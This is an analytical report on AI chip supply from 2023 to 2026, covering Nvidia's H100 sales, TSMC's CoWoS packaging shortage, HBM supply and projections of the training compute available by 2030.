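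Packaging capacity was much tighter. An H100 package has one computing die and six positions for memory stacks, three on each side. Each stack measures about 11 by 11 millimetres. If the die is 26 millimetres wide, the maximum for one exposure, together they cover 48 by 33 millimetres before allowing for gaps. A wafer holds about 28 or 29 interposers slightly larger than that, so 2 million packages need about 70,000 CoWoS wafers. Even a small increase in interposer size, to 52 by 36 millimetres, reduces the number per wafer to about 24 and raises the requirement to 83,000 wafers.

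In 2023, TSMC could process about 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month. It planned to reach 11,000 by the end of the year and about 20,000 by the end of 2024, with Nvidia using around half, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. Half of the 2023 rate is 48,000 wafers a year, which is enough for just under 1.4 million H100s, so even the bottom of Nvidia's range depended on new packaging lines. If capacity rose steadily from 11,000 to 20,000, Nvidia's half would be 93,000 wafers in 2024. That would cover 2 million H100s and leave about a quarter for its other chips.

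The H100 package has six positions for stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the standard H100 uses only five stacks of 16 gigabytes each. A piece of blank silicon usually fills the sixth position to support the structure. Two million H100s would use 10 million stacks, or 160 million gigabytes. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, that memory would cost $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. Micron has estimated the 2024 HBM market at about $18 billion.

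| Input | Needed for 2 million H100s | Supply used for comparison | Share of that supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 31,000 to 44,000 | 1.8 million a year on TSMC's 5 nm lines | about 2% |
| CoWoS wafers | about 70,000 | 96,000 a year at TSMC's 2023 rate | about 73% |
| HBM stacks | 10 million, costing $1.6–3.2 billion | $18 billion in sales in 2024 | 9% to 18% |

HBM was scarcer in 2023 than the memory figure suggests. Most H100s used HBM3, the newest generation at the time, and SK Hynix had over 95% of the HBM3 market. Samsung was due to start shipping HBM3 in the second half of 2023, while Micron was still struggling to make the best version of the previous generation. Patel and colleagues considered both HBM and CoWoS packaging bottlenecks, and thought CoWoS was the tighter one. Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's server business, also blamed packaging for the delays. According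 to AIwire, he denied that Nvidia had misjudged demand or that too many of TSMC's wafers were defective.

### From wafer to working server

New packaging lines could not immediately increase the number of working H100s. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) traces a hypothetical order that Nvidia places in March. TSMC spends several months turning blank wafers into finished dies, then packages and tests the chips. Foxconn mounts each chip on a module. Wistron puts eight modules on a baseboard with cooling and four switch chips that connect the GPUs, then tests the assembled board.

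In July, four to five months after production began, Nvidia ships the baseboards to server makers and records the revenue. A server maker such as Super Micro still has to build the server and often helps install it on another continent, so it may not record revenue until October. CoreWeave starts renting out the GPUs in November, eight months after Nvidia's order. Patel and colleagues exaggerated the delays to show why companies in the same supply chain reported such different results that summer, and they say each step is usually faster. But Pascal's estimate, which came from one of his contacts, is no shorter, at six months from the start of production to a saleable H100.

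Nvidia shortened the wait by ordering dies well before it could package them. TSMC stored the almost finished wafers, an arrangement known as a die bank, and completed them when packaging capacity became available. With dies already in storage, a new CoWoS line could add to Nvidia's sales in about eight weeks, the time needed for packaging and the steps after it.

Capacity added in the last weeks of 2024 came too late for that year's target, because a chip sold in December had to enter packaging by about early November. Packaging for 2024 sales ran from November 2023 to October 2024, when TSMC's planned capacity was about a tenth lower than over the calendar year. The target would still have fitted within Nvidia's half of that capacity.

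Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. Because of the delay, many of the H100s sold in late 2024 probably were not used until 2025.

### Inferring Nvidia's sales from its revenue

To estimate Nvidia's chip sales from revenue and price, analysts first subtract what it earned from other products:

chips sold = (revenue from AI computing products − revenue from everything else in that category) ÷ average price per chip

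Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts with Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which excludes most networking equipment. That revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which ran from late January 2024 to 26 January 2025. Software and cloud services made up perhaps 3% of it, which leaves about $99 billion for hardware. Analysts put sales of the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, at about $12 billion, and Nvidia reported $11 billion from the first Blackwell chips. Subtracting both leaves about $76 billion for H100s and H200s.

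Epoch AI's central estimate of the average price in 2024 is $28,200, which gives 2.7 million chips. The low end of its price range, $25,000, gives 3.0 million, and the high end, $32,000, gives 2.4 million. Sales of only 2 million would imply an average price of about $38,000. Most reports from 2024 give lower prices. SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $20,000 to $23,000 that September, after a price cut.

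Epoch AI repeats this calculation for each quarter, drawing thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs.

| Quarter | H100s and H200s sold | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 422,000 | 356,000–501,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 551,000 | 467,000–647,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 649,000 | 552,000–762,000 |
| Q3 2024 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 681,000 | 580,000–797,000 |

The estimates for the four quarters of 2024 add up to 2.67 million. Their lower bounds add up to 2.28 million, which is still above the reported target. This lower total is conservative because it assumes that all four estimates are too high. That could happen, since one wrong assumption about price would affect them all.

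Price is the weakest part of the method. Customers negotiate their own discounts, and Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. The H200's extra memory probably added about $4,000 to the price, but Nvidia has never said how many H200s it sold. A much simpler calculation by Epoch AI treated every chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100 and assumed a price of $20,000 to $40,000. It gave roughly 3 million H100-equivalents sold from the start of 2022 to mid-2024, while the newer quarterly estimates for Nvidia add up to about 2.6 million.

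The one direct check on Epoch AI's estimates is Huang's statement in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for the same period add up to 4.3 million. Scaling them down to match Huang's total would reduce the 2024 figure to about 2.5 million. Sales in 2024 could have been below 2 million only if Nvidia sold over 20% more in the other years than Epoch AI estimates.

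Huang's two numbers imply an average price of $25,000 per chip, but Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue attributes $126 billion to these chips, or about $30,000 each if Nvidia sold 4.2 million. Rounding could explain some of the gap. Huang's figure is also not a fully independent test of Epoch AI's model. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a code error that had made prices too high and chip counts too low. Correcting it pushed the count above Nvidia's disclosed total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started, according to its *Changelog*.

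### Whether Nvidia met the plan

If H200s count, Nvidia exceeded the plan. The Financial Times mentioned only the H100, though, and Nvidia had not announced the H200 at the time. H200 sales began to grow in the second quarter of 2024, and at least one analyst expected the chip to make up most Hopper sales in the second half. If two thirds of the 1.47 million chips sold in that half were H200s, and few of the chips sold earlier in the year were, Nvidia sold about 1.7 million H100s in 2024, which is within the reported range. Counting both models makes more sense, because the H200 uses the same computing die and replaced the H100 in Nvidia's product line.

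Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia also sold about 960,000 H20s, another Hopper chip, in 2024. Including them brings the total to 3.6 million, but together they had only about as much computing capacity as 144,000 H100s.

The figure of 550,000 for 2023 was probably too low as well. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 890,000 H100s that year, and Nvidia's revenue supports the higher number. At $30,000 each, 550,000 H100s would have brought in $16.5 billion, but Nvidia's compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2024 was $38.9 billion. By Epoch AI's estimates, sales of the H800, the older A100 and the A100's Chinese version account for only about $7 billion of the difference. The Financial Times was more accurate about growth, reporting that Nvidia aimed to at least triple its output. By Epoch AI's estimates, sales of H100s and H200s tripled.

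Other published counts for 2023 are too high to be counts of H100s. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* reports an Omdia estimate of 500,000 H100s in one quarter. Nvidia's data centre revenue that quarter was $14.5 billion, which is at most $29,000 per chip because the total also includes networking equipment and other GPUs. TechInsights counted 3.76 million data centre GPUs for the year, according to TweakTown. The year's compute revenue works out to about $10,300 for each of them, so the count must consist largely of cheaper models.

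Nvidia could exceed the target because TSMC added packaging capacity faster than it had planned in 2023. By the end of 2024, capacity was approaching 40,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce, about twice the 20,000 expected a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and JP Morgan estimates 192,000, both about double the 93,000 implied by the original plan. At 28 or 29 packages per wafer, the H100s, H200s and H20s sold that year would have needed roughly 130,000 wafers. Much of the rest probably went into Blackwell chips, which have larger interposers, so fewer packages fit on each wafer.

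Microsoft was the largest buyer of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in 2024, with 485,000 by Omdia's estimate, according to heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*. That would be about 18% of the H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's total. Some were for OpenAI, but Omdia could not tell how many.

The H100 shortage began to ease in the first quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Blackwell Shipments Imminent, Total CoWoS Capacity Expected to Surge by Over 70%* (2024). That was earlier than most forecasts. In July 2023, Patel, Xie and Wong expected GPU shortages to last through the second quarter of 2024 (*AI Expansion*, 2023). That September, TSMC expected them to last another 18 months, according to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2023). TSMC's forecast covered every chip that needed CoWoS, including Blackwell, so relief for H100 buyers did not prove it wrong. Epoch AI estimates that sales of H100s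 and H200s also first passed 500,000 a quarter in the first quarter of 2024, the rate needed to sell 2 million in a year.

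## The shortage of chip packaging, 2023 to early 2025

From 2023 until early 2025, TSMC could make more computing dies for AI chips than it could package. Its CoWoS packaging had been a small business until almost every designer of AI chips suddenly needed it. TSMC expanded it quickly, but by the time supply had nearly caught up with demand, memory had become scarcer than packaging.

### Why packaging ran short first

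In July 2023, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company could make enough wafers for AI chips but could not fully meet demand for CoWoS packaging. He expected some relief towards the end of 2024, according to TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). Processors for AI servers, including ordinary CPUs, made up only about 6% of TSMC's revenue, and weak demand for almost everything else had left it with idle wafer lines but no spare packaging capacity. It expected its total revenue to fall by about 10% that year.

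Packaging an AI chip also takes much longer than putting an ordinary chip in a case. In the original version, CoWoS-S, TSMC etches holes into a silicon wafer, fills them with copper and builds layers of wiring on top. It then bonds the computing dies and memory stacks to the wafer with thousands of tiny solder bumps and seals them in resin. Finally, it grinds the back of the wafer down to the copper, cuts the wafer into separate packages and mounts each one on a substrate.

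New packaging lines need specialised equipment. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 suppliers quoted delivery times of at least seven to nine months. If delivery took about as long in 2023, the machines TSMC ordered in July 2023 would have arrived in early 2024, around the time the H100 shortage began to ease. That is still quick by the standards of chip factories. TrendForce notes that CoWoS does not need EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each.

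Price had little to do with the shortage, because no amount of money could have finished new packaging lines by the summer of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that processing a CoWoS-S wafer costs $12,000. Each wafer holds 28 H100s, so after allowing for a few failures, packaging cost about $440 per chip, less than 2% of what Nvidia charged. Nvidia could have paid several times as much and still made a large profit.

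### Larger packages and the change for Blackwell

The H100's computing die nearly fills a single lithography exposure of 26 by 33 millimetres, so Nvidia used two dies to make a bigger chip. The B200, the first widely sold Blackwell GPU, has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, with eight memory stacks beside them. Laid out edge to edge, these parts cover a square about 52 or 53 millimetres wide. With gaps between them, they need slightly more than the 2,700 square millimetres available on a CoWoS-S interposer.

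Nvidia therefore switched to CoWoS-L, the version with polymer layers and silicon bridges, which was harder to make. Silicon, polymer and the substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package can bend and break its connections. In May 2024, Nvidia told investors that Blackwell shipments would begin that quarter and increase in the next. In August, it said it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve the yield (the share of chips that pass testing) and that volume production would start in the quarter from November to January. The change delayed Nvidia by roughly three months. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had resolved the yield problem by late 2024.

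When a package fails, the dies and memory inside it are wasted. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that each B200 contains $2,900 of memory and $900 of computing dies, and that failures add about $1,000 to the cost of each working chip. Those numbers imply that about one package in five failed. The cost of failures could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700 per working chip, but CoWoS-S was clearly more reliable, with 95% to 99% of packages working.

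Larger packages also mean fewer chips per wafer. The table shows how many fit on a round wafer 300 millimetres across if TSMC leaves 3 millimetres unused at the edge. The sizes of the two later packages come from TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

| Package | Size, in exposures | Packages per wafer | Computing dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 2 | 28 | 28 |
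| B200 | just over 3 | 16 | 32 |
| Largest in volume production, August 2026 | 5.5 | 9 | – |
| Planned for 2028 | 14 | 3 | about 30 |

The number of packages falls by almost 90% from the first row to the last, but the number of computing dies barely changes. Counting chips therefore makes packaging look scarcer than it is when production shifts to bigger chips. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's rated speed, so a wafer of 16 B200s carries about 30% more computing capacity than a wafer of 28 H100s, provided all the packages work. If fewer than about three quarters of the B200s work, the wafer yields less computing capacity than one full of working H100s. This may well have happened to Nvidia in the first months of Blackwell production.

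Three square packages of that size leave about half of a round wafer empty. TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels instead, and plans pilot production for mid-2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

### TSMC's capacity from 2023 to 2026

TSMC describes the growth of its CoWoS capacity but does not publish the number of wafers. In July 2023, it said capacity would double in 2024. According to TrendForce, Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging business, said in August 2026 that capacity had nearly doubled every year for three years. TSMC has forecast average growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply capacity by at least 19.

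The absolute figures come from analysts and equipment suppliers. Epoch AI collected those for the first three years below, TrendForce reported the 2026 estimate, and Chen reported the 2027 estimate. The growth column compares midpoints.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
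| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (expected) | at least 200,000 | at least 1.5 times |

These estimates fit TSMC's statements well, although both could ultimately come from the same people. TSMC comfortably beat its July 2023 target. Its capacity at the end of 2024 was at least 2.2 times that of a year earlier.

The figure for the end of 2026 is less certain. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 a month, based on other industry reports. The higher range is more likely, because TrendForce cites investors who expect about 1.3 million units, presumably wafers, over the year. That is an average of 108,000 a month. TSMC started the year at about 70,000, so with steady growth it would have to finish at around 145,000 to reach that average. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) cites an estimate of 130,000 and a plan to reach 260,000 by 2028.

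Even in mid-2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC's packaging capacity to reach only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and thought a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. It expected Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs to slow and US export restrictions to cut sales to China sharply. TSMC is now on course to have about one and a half times as much capacity as DIGITIMES predicted, and customers still want more.

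### Working backwards from chip sales

Capacity figures don't show who used the packaging. To find out, Epoch AI built a set of accounts covering Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It starts with its estimates of how many chips of each type they sold, then calculates what went into them:

advanced logic wafers = chips ÷ (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

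CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes everything in it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Nvidia sold 100,000 B200s in the second quarter of 2025. About 65 dies fit on a logic wafer, enough for 32.5 chips. In its cost estimate for the B200, Epoch AI takes 60% as the most likely die yield and $15 as the most likely price for a gigabyte of memory. It gives a range of 65% to 95% for the packaging yield, of which 80% is the midpoint. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia would have needed:

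- 100,000 ÷ (32.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) = about 6,400 logic wafers
- 100,000 ÷ (16 × 0.8) = about 7,800 CoWoS wafers
- 100,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.8 = $360 million of HBM

Much of this work took place before the quarter in which Nvidia sold the chips. Epoch AI therefore dates the use of logic wafers to 12 weeks before the sale, and the use of packaging and memory to 8 weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if sales were spread evenly, 12/13 of the logic wafers were used in the first quarter of 2025. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI rounds the share to two thirds. Finally, it compares these amounts with manufacturers' total supply in that quarter.

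| | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for 100,000 B200s | 6,400 | 7,800 | $360 million |
| Used in the first quarter | 5,900 | 5,200 | $240 million |
| Total supply in that quarter | 762,000 | about 130,000 | $6.5 billion |
| Share of supply | 0.8% | 4% | 4% |

An order of AI chips uses five times as large a share of the world's chip packaging as it does of the world's advanced logic wafers. A designer that wants to double its output therefore runs short of packaging long before it has to compete for a large share of TSMC's wafers.

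Epoch AI estimates each total differently. For logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then adjusts for TSMC's market share of about 90%. For memory, it divides a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For CoWoS, it assumes that capacity changed at a constant rate between the year-end figures in the table above. The CoWoS total is the weakest of the three because neither TSMC's revenue nor any other published account confirms it.

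As with its sales estimates, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times with random values from those ranges. In the B200 example, a packaging yield of 65% would raise the requirement to 9,600 CoWoS wafers, and a yield of 95% would lower it to 6,600.

Sales figures also exclude chips that a company has made but not sold. Epoch AI estimates these for Nvidia and AMD by dividing the value of the inventory in their accounts by the production cost per chip. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Manufacturing partners hold Google's and Amazon's unsold chips, so for these two companies Epoch AI extrapolates the growth in production through 2025 into early 2026.

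The unsold chips include 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia could not deliver to China after the export restrictions of April 2025. TSMC packaged most of them the previous winter, when capacity was tightest. At about 27 working chips per wafer, they took 22,000 to 26,000 CoWoS wafers, about a tenth of TSMC's capacity over the two quarters spanning that winter. TSMC could have packaged several hundred thousand H200s instead, though it could not simply have used the same lines for Blackwell, which needed CoWoS-L.

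### Who used TSMC's packaging

The four designers together took 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell. The wafer counts below are approximate because they are based on Epoch AI's percentages and capacities interpolated linearly between the midpoints of the year-end ranges.

| Quarter | TSMC's capacity, wafers | Four designers' share | Wafers they used |
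|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 107,000 | 98% | 105,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 129,000 | 99% | 127,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 153,000 | 83% | 127,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 178,000 | 86% | 153,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 202,000 | 84% | 170,000 |

Between the first and second quarters of 2025, TSMC added capacity for about 24,000 wafers, but the four designers used no more than before. If the estimates are right, something other than total packaging capacity must have limited them. HBM is the most likely cause, since the same four companies were taking a rapidly growing share of it. The type of packaging mattered too. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needed, stayed scarce.

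Over all of 2025, Nvidia took 59% of the packaging capacity, up from 53% in 2024. Google took about 13%, AMD about 9% and Amazon roughly 7%. Other estimates for AMD are close to each other, at 52,000 wafers from JP Morgan and 55,000 from Epoch AI. The estimates for Google differ more. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, which orders Google's chips. Broadcom also works for other customers, so JP Morgan's figure may include some of their chips.

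The four designers used only a small part of the world's advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's summary of the data puts their share at about 11% in 2024 and 2025. Its detailed methodology gives 7% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, and a separate Epoch AI analysis gives 12% for 2025. All these estimates support Wei's statement that wafers were not the problem, though AI designers have since begun to compete harder for wafers made on TSMC's 3 nm process.

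Epoch AI's figures for packaging also disagree. The summary says the four designers still take 80% to 85% of CoWoS supply, which was their share after the first quarter of 2025. Their average for the whole year, including the higher first quarter, was 87%. The separate analysis says they took over 90%, mainly because it assumes a smaller supply. It counts packaging from about November 2024 to November 2025, so it leaves out the end of 2025, when capacity was highest. Its total is 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, while the quarterly accounts imply about 644,000. Dividing the same wafer use by the smaller total raises the designers' share from 87% to between 90% and 97%. A similar difference in the total explains most of the gap between the 10% and 12% figures for logic wafers. The two analyses also treat inventory differently, so they would not match exactly even with the same supply.

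### What the accounts leave uncertain

In the last quarter of 2025, 16% of CoWoS capacity, or about 32,000 wafers, did not go to any of the four designers. Epoch AI labels this remainder "Other". Some of it may have gone to Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, which also design AI chips but which Epoch AI does not track. Some lines may have stood idle while TSMC was bringing them into use. The remainder may also reflect errors in the estimates of chip count, yield or capacity. It is more reliable for the whole year than for a single quarter. In almost all of the 10,000 draws, the four companies used no more packaging than TSMC had in 2025, so some capacity probably did go to other buyers or stay unused.

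The estimate for the first quarter of 2025 is the least certain. In many of the draws for that quarter, the four designers use more than 100% of the supply, which is impossible. A share of 99% therefore means that their estimated use was about as large as the estimated supply, not that exactly 1% was left over.

AI chip designers' high share of CoWoS use doesn't prove there was a shortage. They would buy most of the CoWoS packaging TSMC sold even if it had far too much capacity, because hardly anyone else needs it. A product can also be scarce when AI chips use only a tenth of it, if phone and PC makers want the rest. Epoch AI's accounts are most useful for showing how pressure on supply changed over time. The evidence that packaging limited production comes from TSMC, which said so in 2023, and from customers who waited months for their chips.

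### Outside suppliers and the narrowing gap in 2026

Chip designers have begun to send packaging work to companies other than TSMC. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) names SPIL and Amkor, which package chips for other companies, as beneficiaries. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, attributes much of the growth of SPIL's parent company, ASE, to TSMC's shortage. According to investors cited by TrendForce, such companies could add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000.

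Intel's EMIB process embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a large interposer. Its newest version can join parts covering more than six exposures. When an analyst asked Wei in July 2026 whether EMIB threatened TSMC, he said he welcomed it. TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript (2026). He had a commercial reason to welcome it, because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and can sell more of them if other companies package the chips.

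Jun He sounded more optimistic a month later, saying that TSMC had not fully met demand but was "getting very close". The investors TrendForce cited expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% in June to about 10% by the end of the year. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) concludes that packaging had already stopped being the tightest constraint in the first half of 2026, but its figures for the gap come from TrendForce, so it is not independent evidence.

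Such a gap is hard to measure because nobody can observe demand directly. TSMC asks both its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them how many chips they want. Wei said he believed each customer individually, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because they all plan aggressively. TSMC also checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. If customers' combined orders exceed what they can use, the real shortage is smaller than the reported one.

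Reports from the autumn suggest that supply was still short. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described CoWoS capacity as insufficient. In October, TSMC was considering a price increase of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC has not confirmed this. Even a 10% shortfall would be large in absolute terms. If TSMC can process 130,000 wafers a month and that covers 90% of demand, customers want about 14,000 more a month, roughly TSMC's entire monthly capacity at the end of 2023.

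## Projections from 2024 and 2025 of the computing power chip factories could supply

While TSMC was expanding its packaging lines, four studies from 2024 and 2025 used different methods to estimate how much computing power the whole industry could supply by 2030 or later. None projected that chip production alone would halt the growth of AI computing before 2030, but they differed on whether electricity, skilled workers or long construction times would slow it first. Packaging has so far grown faster than the earliest study assumed, and in 2026 company leaders still named chips as their main bottleneck.

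### From a number of chips to a training run

The largest model that a developer can train depends on four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration in seconds

An H100 has a rated speed of about 2e15 FLOP/s (2 followed by 15 zeros) for 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed a chip reaches in practice, and a common assumption is 40%, which gives 8e14 FLOP/s. Over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, one H100 would perform 1.26e22 FLOP and 16 million would perform 2e29.

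*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, used a training run of 2e29 FLOP as its benchmark. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, and would reach that level after six more years at the same pace. This would be a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which used about 2e25 FLOP. Training compute had increased by the same factor between GPT-2, which generated rudimentary text in 2019, and GPT-4.

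Epoch AI assumed that one company could obtain at most about a fifth of the world's chips, so there would have to be about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide for one company to have nearly 20 million. By the same method, a company with a quarter of the 2 million H100s planned for 2024 could do 6e27 FLOP in six months, about 3% of the target.

### How many chips one developer could have in 2030

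Epoch AI expected annual AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year until 2030. It based this range mainly on packaging and HBM, the two inputs in shortest supply at the time. TSMC had recently expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity by 30% to 100% a year and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected HBM production volume to grow 45% a year. Forecasts of chip demand also fell within Epoch AI's range. After allowing for price increases, TSMC's forecast for AI servers implied about 35% more chips a year, and AMD's forecast of 70% market growth implied about 60% more.

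In Epoch AI's model, chips also get 44% faster each year. If the number of chips produced grows 60% a year, the computing capacity produced each year grows by a factor of 2.3 (1.6 × 1.44). Older chips remain useful, so the model adds up the capacity of all chips produced so far.

Epoch AI also estimated what share of the world's AI computing capacity one developer could use for training. Google probably had the largest stock of AI chips at the beginning of 2024, with about a third of the world's capacity. Some of a company's chips have to serve its customers, so as a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumed that running last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. If training compute quadruples every year, inference then needs a quarter as much compute as training the new models, which leaves 80% of the company's total for training. Multiplying a third by 80% gives about 26% of the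 world's capacity, with a range of 16% to 40%.

The table below is a simplified version of the calculation. It starts with 2 million H100s made in 2024, leaves out earlier chips and makes no allowance for chips wearing out.

| Yearly growth in number of chips | Chips made in 2030 | World stock at end of 2030, H100-equivalents | 26% of stock at start of 2030 | 26% of stock at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
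| 30% | 10 million | 180 million | 25 million | 47 million |
| 60% | 34 million | 530 million | 59 million | 137 million |
| 100% | 128 million | 1.7 billion | 158 million | 454 million |

Epoch AI ran its full model many times with random values for each input. Its central estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run, with an 80% chance that the number lies between 20 million and 400 million. A simplified version of the model gives nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from how fast production grows.

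Epoch AI calculated that a developer with 100 million H100-equivalents could do a training run of 9e29 FLOP. At 40% utilisation these chips do 8e22 operations a second, so the run would take 11 million seconds, or about 130 days. The study allowed for runs of two to nine months, in which the same chips would do about 4e29 to 1.9e30 FLOP. Uncertainty about the number of chips has a larger effect, and the full range of training runs that chip supply could support is 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

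By this estimate, chip factories could supply a training run more than four times as large as needed to stay on trend. Only the low end of the estimate's range falls below the size needed.

Wafer supply had little effect on the estimate because AI chip production could grow much faster than wafer output by taking wafers from phones and PCs. Epoch AI expected the output of advanced wafers to grow by only 5% to 20% a year, and TSMC's total wafer capacity had grown 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of the most advanced wafers in 2022. Epoch AI assumed that data centre GPUs would use around 20% of all advanced wafers produced up to 2030.

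The 20% assumption suits moderate growth better than fast growth. If each wafer yields 45 working dies, making the 34 million chips in the table's middle row would take about 740,000 wafers in 2030. TSMC could make about 2.2 million wafers a year on its 5 nm and 3 nm processes in early 2024. If that capacity grew 5% to 20% a year, it would reach 2.9 million to 6.6 million wafers in 2030, and AI chips would use 11% to 25% of it. The 128 million chips in the bottom row would use 43% to 95%. AI chip output could therefore double every year until 2030 only if phone and PC makers gave up a large part of their supply.

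### Electricity before chips

Epoch AI also estimated the largest training run that electricity, training data and communication delays would allow in 2030. Delays limit the size of a run because chips must compute a model's layers one after another and exchange results in between, so beyond some point extra chips no longer shorten the run.

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030, FLOP (80% range) |
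|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site (1–5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Electricity across several sites (2–45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Communication delays | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The scarcest input limits how large a training run can be. Given all the constraints, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which is just enough to continue the trend. It expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

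Epoch AI's estimate for electricity started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that drew up to 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The best-supplied US developer could draw about 8 gigawatts across several sites, which leaves a much thinner margin than the one for chips.

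The ranking was uncertain because the ranges for electricity and chips overlap widely. Epoch AI also thought electricity would be easier to expand if companies planned three to five years ahead. Many firms can build power plants, and some gas plants take less than two years to construct, but only a few companies can expand chip production.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment continues. The report probably doesn't support this conclusion independently, because it uses the same estimate that one company could hold 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips.

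### The largest system in June 2030

A simpler method is to extrapolate from the growth of the biggest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Its growth rates are based on the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Total performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, hardware cost by 1.9 and power by about 2.

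In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. June 2030 is five and a quarter years later, so the same growth rates give:

- 200,000 chips × 1.6^5.25 = 2.4 million chips
- $7 billion × 1.9^5.25 = $203 billion
- 300 megawatts × 2^5.25 = 11.4 gigawatts

Pilz and colleagues give figures of 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. The first two are the same numbers rounded. The third is lower because they found that power doubled every 13 months rather than every 12, which lowers the total by almost 3 gigawatts over five years.

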